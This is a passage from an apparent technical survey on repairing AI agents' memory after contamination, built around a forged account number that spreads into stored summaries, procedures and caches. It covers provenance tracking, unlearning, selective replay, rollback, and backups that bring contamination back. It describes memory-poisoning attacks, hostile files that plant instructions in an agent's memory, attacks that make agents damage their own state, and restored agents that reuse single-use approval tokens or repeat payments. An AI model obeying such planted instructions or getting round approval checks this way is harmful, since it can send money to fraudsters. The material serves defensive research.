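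A smaller study found a less certain benefit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, asked 300 questions about memories that had partly gone out of date. Their system made 3 errors when it carried changes through to descendants and 11 when it didn't, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Each store held only six old memories, and the model saw five items at a time, so it nearly always saw the new evidence. In the Tether tests, the notice of a failure and the items it affected were often far apart, which is also more likely in a store that an agent has filled over months.

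### When the record of edges is incomplete

MemoRepair can withdraw only the items that its recorded influence edges reach. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in MemTX, which does not repair unrecorded derivations. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of missing edges by deleting a random share of MemoRepair's influence edges and counting the affected items that stayed in use.

A simple calculation that is not in the paper comes close to its results. Suppose an item is withdrawn only if all n edges connecting it to the corrected record are present, and each edge is independently missing with probability p. The item then stays in use with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column uses n = 19.

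| Edges lost | Affected items still in use | 1 − (1 − p)¹⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

The leaks look as if each item depended on about 19 recorded edges, all of which had to be intact. That number was fitted to four results, not measured. Chains of 19 links would be surprising, because the largest cascades in the tests had only tens of items, and an item connected to the source by several routes should be harder to miss. In the running example, P depends on just two edges, from W to S and from S to P, so losing 1% of edges at random would leave P in use about 2% of the time.

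Tether's results follow the same pattern with shorter chains. When Wang and colleagues removed 5%, 10% and 20% of its edges, the agent published 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2% of the items with a failed ancestor. These rates were close to those obtained by multiplying the failure rate without Tether at each distance d by 1 − (1 − p)ᵈ. They are lower than MemoRepair's leak rates partly because they count an agent's actions, and an agent may recheck an item even when its memory records the item as passed.

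Losses in real use may be larger than those in the MemoRepair test. Tether's model recovered 99.8% of the edges when users stated a dependency in the same message that asked for the check. In another set of histories, users stated some dependencies in a separate session. When those dependencies came before the check, the model recovered 84% of the edges and the agent published 9.4% of the items with a failed ancestor. When they came afterwards, the model recovered 66% of the edges and the agent published 22.1% of those items. Across these histories, the agent published 1 of 370 items with a failed ancestor when the chain of edges was complete, and 40 of 81 when an edge was missing.

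A stored item can depend on records that don't exist yet when the agent writes it. Suppose the agent stores a list of suppliers to pay this month, and a new supplier joins the next day. The list is now incomplete, although none of the records behind it has changed. In the MemShift tests, a memory that tracked only the records the model had cited missed 16.9% of the changed items after revisions and 32.4% after changes of definition, mostly for reasons like this. Tracking every record of the relevant type cut the misses to 0.6% or less, but it also marked more than 99% of the unchanged items for renewal, which amounted to rebuilding nearly everything at regular intervals.

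False edges did less harm in Tether's tests. When the researchers added one false edge for every five real ones, the agent ran 0.30 checks per unaffected item instead of 0.15, but was no less safe. So if a checking tool is available, it makes sense to record doubtful edges too. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* suggests labelling each dependency as verified, guessed or unknown, so that software can choose what to recheck without treating the record as complete. Where a single mistake would do too much harm, Wang and colleagues recommend that an agent with incomplete edges verify everything.

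### Repairing fine-tuned weights

Suppose the company has trained an adapter on old payment notes. Even if MemoRepair withdraws S, P and C, the adapter may still lead the model to produce the old account number. Retraining the adapter without the bad data is the most thorough remedy, but it takes a lot of compute. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing weights, using a forget set of examples to suppress and a reference set of examples to preserve. MemoRepair builds both sets from the provenance records.

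Zhao and colleagues tested this on an adapter trained on ToolBench data. They compared using an unlearning method called LUNE, using MemoRepair to withdraw and repair stored items, and using both.

| Repair | Actions that used invalid information | Suppression of the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7% |
| Weights only | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Stored items only | 0% | 12.5% |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% |

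Neither method did much to fix the problem the other addresses. Most actions still drew on outdated summaries and procedures after LUNE alone. MemoRepair alone changed the weights little, so the zero in the middle column evidently excludes information that remains in the adapter.

Full retraining suppressed 91.8% of the forget set but needed 8.4 times as much computing time as LUNE. The adapters passed MemoRepair's final test 84.9% of the time after LUNE and 92.5% after retraining. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that any of these methods erases the data completely. An operator who needs to be sure that an account number is completely erased should keep the adapter out of use and train a new one.

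### Correcting the caches that speed up a model

The software that runs the model can also hold derived state. A model has to process all the text in its prompt before it can answer, and the software can save the results, called the key-value (KV) cache, and reuse them when the same text comes up again. If the software looks up a cache by the exact text, it won't reuse the old results after a correction, because the new text no longer matches. But if it looks up the cache by the identity of a memory, it may load results computed from the old version of W after finance has corrected the text.

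*PLACEMEM* (Ganguly, 2026) stores each memory as a "capsule", a versioned record of the text, its origin, its period of validity and any caches made from it. When someone corrects a capsule, PLACEMEM follows the dependencies and blocks the affected summaries, indexes and caches together.

In a trial of 48 turns with three corrections, a version without this step reused outdated state 17 times, and the full system never did. Both cut the delay before a response by more than 60% compared with using no cache. However, the trial replaced the language model with a stand-in that returned a fixed response, so the delays reflect only the surrounding software's running time.

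Ganguly then ran a smaller test with a real model of 230 million parameters. The model gave the corrected answer in none of 27 turns after a correction without invalidation, and in all 27 with invalidation. The software placed either the old or the new summary in the prompt, and the model only had to repeat an identifier from it. The result confirms that PLACEMEM selected the right version of the memory. It doesn't show how a larger model would behave if it read the corrected text alongside a cache computed from the old text.

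## Rebuilding memory after contamination

Suppose finance learns on 20 April that web page W is a forgery but doesn't yet have the supplier's real account number. The operator has already withdrawn W, summary S, procedure P and cached answer C. The agent can no longer use the false number, but it has also lost its instructions for paying the supplier, so the operator has to decide what to restore.

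### Deletion, rollback and replay

The operator can delete the bad items, roll the whole store back to an earlier copy, or replay the agent's memory writes without W. Suppose the last copy dates from 1 March. The agent stored W on 3 March and the user's message U on 4 March. It wrote S, P and C soon afterwards and has written 400 unrelated memories since.

| Method | Contamination left | Good memory lost | Cost |
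|---|---|---|---|
| Delete W only | The number in S, P and C | None | One deletion |
| Delete W, S, P and C | Copies that the derivation graph misses | The payment schedule in S and the sound steps in P, though U survives | Four deletions, then new work when the agent next needs these items |
| Roll back to 1 March | None from W | U and the 400 other memories | One restore, plus whatever people have to enter again |
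| Roll back, then repeat every later write without W | Copies that re-enter through later messages | Little, if the log is complete | About 403 model calls |
| Replay only the affected writes | Copies that the derivation graph misses | Little, if the log is complete | Three model calls |

In a selective replay, the agent first rewrites S from U alone, so the new S records that the company pays this supplier monthly after finance approves. The new P should require an account number from finance before payment, and the new C should include the payment schedule but no account number.

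Contamination can survive a replay if a user has repeated it. If a user read C in March and typed the number into a message about another invoice, the derivation graph probably has no edge from C to that message, so both kinds of replay would treat the number as the user's own information. Rolling back without a replay would remove the message, along with everything else from those weeks.

### Deleting the bad without the good

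*MemSecBench* tests whether agents can clean their own memory. In each of its 310 cases, an agent carries out an ordinary task that includes harmful content, such as a false rule about sharing data. If the agent saves the content, the researchers ask it to compare its memory with trusted files and to delete or correct only what is unsafe. The request doesn't identify the bad memory.

A repair succeeds only if the harmful meaning is gone and every required harmless memory remains, even if reworded. An agent that deleted all of S would fail if the payment schedule was a required memory and S held the only copy.

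The researchers ran every case once on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. On average, agents removed the harmful meaning in 86.3% of poisoned cases but kept all the required memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%, and in another 30.2% they removed the harmful meaning but lost at least one required memory. The standard is strict, because losing one required memory counts the same as losing all of them.

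The rate of successful repair varied widely:

| Agent program and memory system | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MiniMax-M3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, own memory files | 46.3% | 70.2% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw with Mem0 | 35.1% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| OpenClaw with A-MEM | 87.6% | 89.4% | 93.3% |
| Hermes, own memory files | 37.1% | 47.3% | 51.2% |
| Hermes with Mem0 | 31.8% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Hermes with A-MEM | 21.2% | 48.9% | 24.0% |

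With A-MEM and GPT-5.5, changing only the agent program and the software connecting it to the memory changed the result from 93.3% to 24.0%. An operator therefore can't tell how well an agent will clean its memory just by knowing which model and memory product it uses.

Each repair also started from the store just after the harmful write, before the agent had time to base procedures and answers on it. Cleaning up after W in April would therefore be harder.

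### Undoing an intrusion in a database or computer

Database administrators faced a similar problem long before AI agents had memories. Ordinary database recovery can cancel a transaction that hasn't finished, but an attacker's transaction may already have finished, and legitimate transactions may have read its results. *Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (Ammann, Jajodia and Liu, 2002) gives algorithms that undo the malicious transactions and the legitimate ones that depended on them, and leave the rest of the database alone. These algorithms need a record of what each transaction read, because administrators can't tell from a log of writes alone which legitimate transactions used the attacker's data.

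*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) extended this approach to a whole Linux computer. Their system, Retro, logs programs' actions and the files and other data they depend on, and saves periodic copies of the files. After an intrusion, the administrator identifies the attacker's first action. Retro rolls back the files that this action changed, replaces the action with a harmless one, and reruns any later actions whose inputs have changed.

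The intrusion recovery system Retro doesn't re-run actions whose inputs are still equivalent after a repair. In one example, an attacker, Eve, adds an account for herself to the password file, and Alice later logs in. Removing Eve's entry changes the file, but Alice's entry is unchanged, so her login doesn't have to run again. An older system, Taser, traced contamination without re-running anything and could wrongly roll back hundreds or thousands of files.

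Retro repaired six of ten test scenarios without human help. In two others the user had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the last two the user had to redo some work by hand. The logging slowed programs by 35–127% and took up 4–150 GB a day, depending on the workload. Kim and colleagues point out that an administrator can't use Retro to undo an intrusion whose logs are gone. Likewise, if an agent's operator keeps logs for only a month, nobody can replay on 20 April what the agent wrote in early March.

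The equivalence test is harder to apply to an agent. A program that looks up Alice's password entry returns only that entry, whereas a model reads a whole web page at once. If someone changes one paragraph of the page, the software can't rule out that the paragraph affected what the model wrote.

### Replaying an agent's writes

Uyar built a small version of this for agent memory in *Selective Revocation and Replay*. The operator names the suspicious records. The software revokes all stored data derived from them, then repeats the affected writes with cleaned inputs. If it can't clean the inputs, it rolls the store back to a checkpoint and replays everything after that point.

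The tests used eight chains of four sessions each. The agent read a hostile file in the first session and stored harmless information in the second. After the repair, the third session tested whether the attack still worked, and the fourth tested whether the agent remembered something useful. The main experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, so its results are exactly repeatable but don't reflect the mistakes a model might make.

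| Method | Attack still works | Useful memory kept, separate entries | Calls, separate entries | Calls, rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | Always | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the suspicious root | Never | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Reset the store | Never | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Revoke descendants, no replay | Never | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Roll back and replay the rest | Never | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | Never | 75% | 9 | 17 |

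Doing nothing also took eight calls, evidently for the follow-up sessions, so selective replay added one call and rollback added nine. Root deletion stopped the attack only because it discarded all the state carried over from earlier sessions, so its row is weak evidence of what happens when an operator deletes W and leaves S in place.

Selective replay had no advantage over rollback when the agent kept its memory as one rolling summary, because the software fell back to rollback every time. Each version of the summary builds on the one before, so a single bad source can affect every later version. Storing facts as separate entries makes them easier to repair.

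Uyar then tested two of the chains with a real model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. In the travel chain, a hostile file contained an instruction to consult a restricted file about reimbursements. The agent stored that instruction along with a harmless fact about a contractor's reimbursement tier. Selective replay revoked four items and repeated two writes, after which the agent used the public travel policy again and still retained the fact about the tier.

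All six live reruns with selective replay succeeded, three on each chain, while the attack remained active in all six reruns without it. This is thin evidence, since a method that failed one time in ten would still pass six independent runs more than half the time. These two chains also had the strongest results. Live runs with rolling summaries were less stable, and a test with a 32-billion-parameter model didn't improve the trade-off.

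Uyar also gives a short proof that the rebuilt memory doesn't depend on the revoked records. The proof assumes that the operator has named every bad record, that all influence between sessions passes through stored items, that the provenance is complete, and that replaying the same inputs always gives the same output. The message in which a user retyped the account number would break the assumption of complete provenance.

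### Repairing the answer as well as the store

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents dependency-guided rollback repair, a method meant to correct both an agent's answer and its memory after a task has gone wrong. Someone must first identify the faulty memories. The method then follows recorded dependencies from those memories through the agent's claims, plans, tool calls and later writes, so a step doesn't count as affected merely because it came later.

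Next, the software checks whether the affected claims have independent support. A claim that cites both a faulty memory and a sound tool result may still be right, so the software keeps it. The software deletes the faulty memories, can quarantine derived memories that have lost their support, and re-runs the affected steps that the final answer needs.

The support check is lenient. Under the published rule, a derived memory survives if any of its recorded links leads back to a trusted source, such as a user's message, even if that source backs only part of the memory. S derives from W and U, so it would survive with the forged number still in it. In how-provenance notation, the rule treats W·U as W + U.

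The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They planted false values, left in place old records that the agent should have replaced, inserted another user's details, or corrupted a summary. A case counted as recovered if the new answer contained all the right facts and none of the planted ones. They then gave the repaired store to a fresh agent, repeated the last request, and counted how many recovered cases failed again.

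| Method | Recovered | Failed again, of those recovered | Recovered and lasting | Harmless memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the store | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every retrieved memory | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
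| The same, re-running most steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

The "recovered and lasting" column, which isn't in the paper, multiplies the recovery rate by the share of recoveries that didn't fail again. It is approximate because the researchers left out follow-up runs they couldn't judge. On this measure, the best rival scores slightly higher than the new method. Re-running most steps scores higher than both, but takes about four times as many calls as the new method.

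Old records caused most of the repeat failures. The method recovered 32 of the 34 cases with an old record, but 25 of those 32 failed again. In these cases, the researchers had also removed the newer record that should have replaced the old one, so deleting the old value left the store without the correct value unless the replay wrote it again. This may explain the failures. None of the recovered cases with planted false values failed again.

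The ranking also depends on the model. With Gemini-3.6-Flash, the rival recovered one more case, and the two methods were about equal on lasting repairs. With Qwen3.6-27B, the new method led on both measures. The new method also recovered 68% of 50 harder cases adapted from another benchmark, most with two to four false memories, compared with 54% for the next best method.

The tests provide little evidence of how well the software cleans up derived memories. Of the 143 that came under suspicion in the 150 cases, 141 passed the support check, and the software quarantined none. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the memory repair mainly deleted the known faults and re-ran the steps that had produced them.

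### Why a rebuilt memory can differ

Programmers can arrange for software built from the same source files, with the same compiler and settings, to be identical every time. Two people can then compare their builds byte for byte, and any difference shows that something in the process changed. Memory text written by a model has no such reference copy, because the model usually picks its words partly at random, the provider may replace the model, and retrieval may put different records in the context window.

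Operators can reduce the variation by lowering the randomness and fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices. Wang and colleagues did both where they could, but users can't set a seed for Gemini-3.6-Flash. Recording the model version, the prompt and the exact inputs also helps, but only while that model is available.

Comparing texts doesn't solve the problem either. "The company pays monthly once finance approves" and "Monthly payments, subject to finance approval" mean the same thing in different words. Dropping "once finance approves" from the first changes only three words but removes a safeguard.

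Repeatable output can also be wrong. In the MemShift tests, Xu and colleagues turned off the randomness, and Qwen3.5-9B still got most of the calculated items wrong. After records changed, it got 36.8% right even on the definitions for which it had selected all the records it needed, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 got 94.4% and 91.7%.

Detecting a changed definition therefore barely improved Qwen3.5-9B's results, but detecting a deletion helped a great deal. A memory system that detected deleted records and had the model rewrite the affected items got 58.2% of them right, compared with 9.0% for one that never detected the deletions. The right response to a deleted record is often to say that the information is gone, which doesn't require a skilled rewrite. So if the available model is weak, deleting S without replacing it may be safer than having the model write a new one.

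Having the model write a program for each calculation makes later rebuilds repeatable, but the program can contain mistakes. After deletions, such programs did 15 percentage points worse than direct rewriting on facts that the model could read from a record, mostly because they returned values for records that no longer existed. Xu and colleagues recommend checking that a record still exists before using a program's output about it. Sending error messages back to the model let more programs run but didn't produce more correct answers, because the damaging mistakes were wrong values, not crashes.

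Changing the model had less effect on memory as a whole. In three tests, at least 97% of the answers that were correct before the change stayed correct. But 32 of the 41 that failed depended on the user's definitions. An operator who rebuilds memory with a new model should therefore test those items first.

### What validation can establish

An operator can search the rebuilt store for the forged number, with and without spaces, and compare each sentence in S with U. The operator can also run P in an isolated environment with a dummy payment tool to confirm that it asks for an account number instead of supplying one. A fresh agent should run this test, because the agent that made the repair may still have the right answer in its context window. In tests by Wang and colleagues, more than a quarter of the repairs that had produced a correct answer failed when a new agent had to rely on the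 store.

The rebuilt memory can pass these checks and still be influenced by W. A search works for an account number because the operator knows what to look for. But W might also have led the agent to conclude that this supplier's invoices don't need checking, and the agent could have recorded that in many different ways, so a search could miss it. The checks also can't show that U is true, because if the user was wrong about monthly payments, a perfect replay reproduces the mistake.

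Running the replay several times and comparing the results can reveal unstable items. But five matching versions of S may share an error, because the same model produced them from the same inputs. Using a model to judge the results also adds errors. The judge in *MemSecBench* disagreed with each of two human annotators on 8–9% of a sample of 500 records. A person should read the new version of P before the agent uses it, because one mistake could send money to a criminal.

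### The payment that has already gone out

None of these methods recovers payment A, and replaying everything the agent did in March might pay the supplier's invoice a second time. Uyar's design avoids this by repeating only memory writes. Wang and colleagues allow a replay to repeat a tool call with outside effects only if the tool can be reset, ignores duplicate requests or has a compensating action.

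A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. Finance can ask its bank to recall payment A, but the recall may fail if the fraudster has already moved the money. The company still owes the supplier, so it also has to make a second payment to the right account, which needs separate approval. Course notes from the University of Washington give as examples cancelling orders after the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010 and offering free credit monitoring after a data breach. Cancelling an order can nearly restore the earlier position, but credit monitoring only limits the harm, because nobody can make the stolen data secret again.

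Retro applies compensating actions automatically when they are available. For example, if a repair changes what a user would have seen on screen, Retro sends the user the differences. If it has no compensating action for a change, it pauses and prompts the administrator to decide what to do. An agent should likewise leave recalling a payment to a person.

The operator also has to tell the people affected. The supplier needs to know why its money is late, and the bank needs to know quickly about the fraud. Anyone who received C needs a correction, because they may have copied the number into a system the repair can't reach.

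The repair has to preserve the record of A. If the operator rolled the store back to 1 March, the agent would lose its note that it had made the payment, and might later report that the company had never paid that invoice. MemTX keeps a log of irreversible effects for this reason. A useful entry gives the amount, date, account and version of P that the agent followed, and is updated with the recall request, the replacement payment and any money still missing. The agent should be able to read that entry but not use it as a source of payment details, because it contains the forged account number.

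## Testing whether a restore brings contamination back

After an operator removes a forged account number from an agent's memory, older copies of that memory may still contain it. If the server fails and the operator restores one of those copies, the number can return, along with expired permissions and tasks the agent has already finished.

The saved copy can take several forms:

| Form | What it holds | Usual purpose |
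|---|---|---|
| Backup | A copy of the stored data on another machine or service | Recovering from loss or damage |
| Snapshot | The state of a system at one moment, often kept on the same system | Returning quickly to that moment |
| Checkpoint | The saved progress of a running task | Continuing the task after an interruption |
| Event log | A list of changes in the order they happened | Repeating the changes, or finding out what happened |

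The terms overlap, since a snapshot copied to another machine also serves as a backup. Products also differ in what they save. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves messages and pending steps but not the files the agent is working on. Cline, a programming assistant, saves project files and lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. E2B, which runs agents on isolated cloud machines, saves a machine's files and running programs. None of these can restore a mailbox or a bank balance to its earlier state.

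### A week with two backups

Suppose the running example takes place over one week. The dates are invented to show what each backup would bring back.

- **Monday:** The store contains the user's message U about the payment schedule. The operator makes a backup in the evening.
- **Tuesday:** The agent reads the forged web page W and writes summary S and procedure P. A colleague also tells it that the supplier now sends invoices as PDFs.
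- **Wednesday:** Finance gives the agent a single-use approval to pay this month's invoice. The operator makes a second backup at noon. In the afternoon, the agent uses the approval and makes payment A.
- **Thursday:** Finance discovers the forgery and revokes W. The agent rewrites S and P without the account number.
- **Friday:** The disk fails and the operator loses the live store.

| Item | After restoring Monday's backup | After restoring Wednesday's backup |
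|---|---|---|
| Message U | Present | Present |
| Note about PDF invoices | Lost | Present |
| W and the original S and P | Absent | Back in use |
| Single-use approval | Absent | Back, and apparently unused |
| Record of payment A | Lost | Lost |
| Revocation of W, and the repaired S and P | Lost | Lost |

Either restore can succeed, with every byte matching the backup. But Wednesday's backup brings W back as a valid record, because finance didn't revoke it until Thursday. A filter that hides revoked records would miss the restored copy of W, which has no revocation mark.

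S and P return as well, so deleting W by hand isn't enough. The search index can also bring items back if the operator restores it from a different day's backup than the main store. Some indexes hold their own copy of the text, so an index from Wednesday could return P even when the main store comes from Monday.

The restore also brings back the approval, which the agent has already used. The restored store has no record of payment A, so the invoice looks unpaid. Because the agent also has the procedure containing the forged account number, it could pay the fraudster a second time.

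Monday's backup avoids most of this, but the invoice still looks unpaid, and finance might approve it again. Monday's store also has no record that W is a forgery, so if the agent visits the page again, it can save the same number and write a new S and P.

### What restored agents did in tests

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested repeated actions and reused approvals. They ran Claude Code with Qwen3-32B, connected to a simulated bank, cloud provider and approval service. The bank refused a second transfer with the same reference number, a common protection against duplicates. Each checkpoint came after the agent had verified a request but before it acted.

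The agent repeated a completed action in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The bank's protection against duplicates works only if a program resends the same request, but the restored agent composed a new one with a new reference number, so the bank treated it as a separate transfer. Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change what it writes.

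In the approval test, the agent received a single-use token, which is signed data that authorises one action. When the approval service checked only the signature, both attempts to reuse a token after a restore succeeded. When the service kept a list of used tokens, it refused every attempt. Two attempts are very few, but a signature check alone can't detect reuse, because using a token doesn't change its signature. Zheng and colleagues also cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a product that stores passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after a restore and nobody could revoke it.

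Wu and colleagues studied a wider range of failures. They use "execution continuity" for the requirement that everything an agent carries across a restore must fit together as it could have done without the restore. They ran 347 benchmark tasks in each of five agent frameworks, restored every run from a randomly chosen checkpoint, and looked for five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Illustration | Share of 1,735 runs |
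|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits part of the agent's state | A file reverts to an unchecked version, but the note that it passed a check remains | 67.2% |
| The saved parts come from different moments | The notes record a successful test, but the files predate the repair | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list includes a former employee | 11.4% |
| A repeated step gives a different result | A random test misses a fault that it found the first time | 67.7% |
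| An outside effect has no record | The agent no longer knows that it created a password | 2.3% |

These figures measure hazards more than actual harm. The researchers defined security-relevant state broadly, as any state that could make the task fail or alter its outcome if changed. But they built attacks on 30 of the confirmed failures using hostile skills, and all 30 worked. The 2.3% probably understates the risk for an agent that pays bills, because few of the benchmark tasks had lasting effects on outside services.

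E2B saves files and running programs together, so it had neither of the first two failures in the table, though it still had the other three. A more complete snapshot therefore helps keep the machine's own state consistent, but it can't show whether a supplier has changed banks since the snapshot was taken.

### Preventing a second payment

Recovery can go wrong whether the agent acts before or after saving its progress. It may pay twice if it crashes after paying but before saving, or never pay if it crashes after recording the payment as made but before paying. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows involving payments, messages and changes to resources, forcing a failure between the two steps each time. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it saved first. Because the failures were forced, the test doesn't measure how often they would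 otherwise occur.

The researchers recommend coordinating with the outside service, for example by sending requests in a form that lets the service recognise repeats. In the example, the payment software, not the model, would create the reference number. The software could compute it from the invoice number, so a second request for the same invoice would carry the same reference and the bank would refuse it. A random reference would work only if the software stored it somewhere the restore couldn't overwrite.

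Zheng and colleagues propose a different defence, called ACRFence, which records every irreversible tool call outside the agent. After a restore, a second model compares each new call with the record. If the two calls mean the same thing, ACRFence returns the earlier result without repeating the action. If they differ in substance, for example in who the recipient is, it blocks the new call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. It also warns the agent before the agent tries to reuse an approval that has already been used.

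The researchers haven't built or tested this defence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be fooled by an attack. For instance, it might mistake next month's payment of the same amount for a repeat of this month's. A reference tied to the invoice would distinguish the two payments without a model's judgement.

### Choosing which copy to restore

Operators often restore the latest copy because it loses the least work. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, distinguish the latest saved copy from the latest one that is still fit to use. Let B be the set of saved copies. Then

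s = the newest copy in B,

ℓ = the newest copy in B that current evidence and rules support.

In the example, s is Wednesday's backup. If the company excludes any copy containing a record it has since revoked, ℓ is Monday's backup.

Zhang and Liu also judge a copy together with what the agent will do next. A company could therefore let the agent start from Wednesday's backup only after the operator removes W, S and P. Sometimes the agent should not continue automatically at all. If nobody knows whether payment A went through, for example, the agent should stop until someone has checked with the bank, even if its memory is clean.

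The researchers tested which saved version the software restored in 24 cases where the newest one had failed a check or a rule had excluded it. Four cases used scripted content, and 20 used documents written by a model. Software that always restored the newest version chose one it should have rejected every time. It restored each version exactly, and the finished work passed its final check in all 24 cases because the agent repaired the fault later. Testing only the restored bytes or the final result would therefore have missed the mistake.

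Because the researchers built these cases to make the newest version the wrong choice, the result doesn't show how often that happens in practice. They also supplied the rules for deciding which copies were acceptable. In 36 further runs, their controller correctly continued 12 times and stopped 24 times, again using facts and rules the researchers had provided. An operator would first have to find out which copies are contaminated.

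Restarting from the beginning is safer in some ways but takes more work. In another of their tests, an agent that failed at the last step of an eight-step task attempted 16 actions in total if it started over and nine if it resumed from a checkpoint.

### Backups of self-hosted agents

The same difficulty arises when an agent runs on its user's own computer. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which hostile text makes such an agent damage its own memory, instructions or settings. The agent has permission to change these files, so the operating system may be unable to distinguish an attack from an ordinary update.

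The main tests covered 23 kinds of damage, which varied by the type of file, the way the agent changed it and the size of the change. Some deleted whole files, while others altered no more than four bytes, enough to change a digit. The backups belonged to a separate account that the agent couldn't write to, so they survived attempts from the agent's account to destroy the stored state. Restoring from them recovered the files correctly after every kind of damage tested.

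The operator still needs a backup from before the attack. Chen and colleagues say that how to choose a trustworthy one is unresolved. The amount of legitimate work lost depended on what the agent had been doing. Their main tests used a single damaging change, but an attacker who made small changes over several weeks could contaminate many scheduled backups before anyone noticed.

Provenance records can narrow the choice of backup. If they show that the agent first stored W on Tuesday morning, Monday's backup is the newest one without it. If the operator knows only that W was in memory by Thursday, Monday's backup might also contain it. The operator would then have to inspect that backup or lose more good memories by restoring an older one.

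### Keeping revocations outside the backup

Wednesday's backup is useful if the operator can reapply finance's Thursday decision, which has to be logged outside the store. If the list of revocations is in the store, a restore replaces Thursday's list with Wednesday's and erases both the revocation of W and the repairs.

The operator should restore the backup on an isolated machine, where the agent has no users and no access to outside tools. The software can then withdraw every item that the log lists as revoked, along with its descendants. Let B now be the set of items in the restored backup, R the set of records currently revoked according to the log, and D(r) the descendants of record r. The items that may return to use straight away are

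B \ ⋃ ({r} ∪ D(r)), taken over every r in R,

where the backslash means "except". In the example, this removes W, S and P and keeps U and the note about PDF invoices. Items with independent support can return later, after the checks used in any other repair.

The software should apply every current revocation, not just those made since the backup, because an older one may not have reached every part of the store. It also has to read reinstatements from the log. If finance revoked a record by mistake on Thursday morning and reinstated it that afternoon, the reinstatement should stand.

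Next, the operator marks the single-use approval as spent, cancels any expired permissions, and adds the record of payment A. The operator can also check the payment records against the bank statement, because the agent may have crashed before it logged a payment. The operator can then bring back the repaired S and P, along with good memories from after the backup, and rebuild the search index from the items that remain. The agent should start answering questions only after these steps, because if it serves a user earlier, it could follow P or copy the forged number into a new memory that the cleanup doesn't cover.

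The log needs to identify W by its web address and a hash of its content, as well as its database number. Otherwise, the agent could save the same page again under a new number and the software wouldn't recognise it. The log also has to survive whatever destroyed the store, so it should be kept on another machine. If the log numbers its entries and a second system stores the latest number, the operator can tell whether entries are missing from the end.

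Zhang and Liu similarly keep a count of attempted actions outside the state that a restore can change. Another of their tests shows why the agent's own software shouldn't control such records. They replaced part of the software with a version that allowed extra actions. When the checking program got its copy of the rules from that software, it accepted the run, because the altered rules matched the altered behaviour. When it used a copy of the rules saved beforehand, it rejected the run, but only after the action had taken place.

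Information carried across a restore can also bring contamination back. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint when it gets stuck. The software restores the agent's context and files together, then adds the agent's summary of the failed attempt. This method had a higher success rate on long engineering tasks than the three other strategies tested, including starting again with notes from earlier attempts. But if the agent had read W during the failed attempt, its summary could contain the forged number. The software should treat such a summary as a descendant of everything the agent had read before writing it.

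### Erased personal data in old copies

A restore can also undo the deletion of personal data. Suppose a customer asks a company to erase a note about an illness, and the agent's operator deletes the note and everything derived from it. The note may still be in last week's backup, and restoring that backup would make it available to the agent again.

Checkpoints can keep such data for a long time. According to Wu and colleagues, LangGraph, Cline and E2B set no default limit on the age or number of checkpoints they keep. Hermes keeps at most 20 per project by default. An operator who sets backups to expire after a month may therefore still have the customer's note in a checkpoint from last year.

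Editing every old copy can be difficult, especially if the backup system blocks changes to protect the copies from attackers. A practical alternative is to give all copies an expiry date, use them only for recovery, and keep a separate list of deletions to repeat after any restore. The list should identify each deleted item by a random identifier, not by the customer's name or the text of the note. It must keep each entry until the last copy containing that item has expired.

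The repeated deletion has to cover everything the first one covered. Ding and colleagues include summaries, embeddings and cached prompts among the places a deletion must reach. The software has to remove the erased note completely from the restored store before staff or the agent can read it.

### How far anyone has tested recovery

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works related to agents with lasting state and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. The count also combines undoing a stored fact or an unfinished task with undoing an effect in the outside world, which is much harder. The researchers conclude that few of the recent designs for governing agents' state have run for long in widely used systems or been exposed to realistic faults.

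Later work has begun to fill this gap. Wu and colleagues restored agents in five working frameworks, although on benchmark tasks. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for recovery from agents' mistakes, restores the situation immediately after an error and checks it against recorded tool outputs, database values and hashes before the model may act. Formal methods can also rule out some faults. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) proves, for a mathematical model of an agent's software, that a restart never leaves an update half done. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) gives a machine-checked contract for how software should save and resume a workflow.

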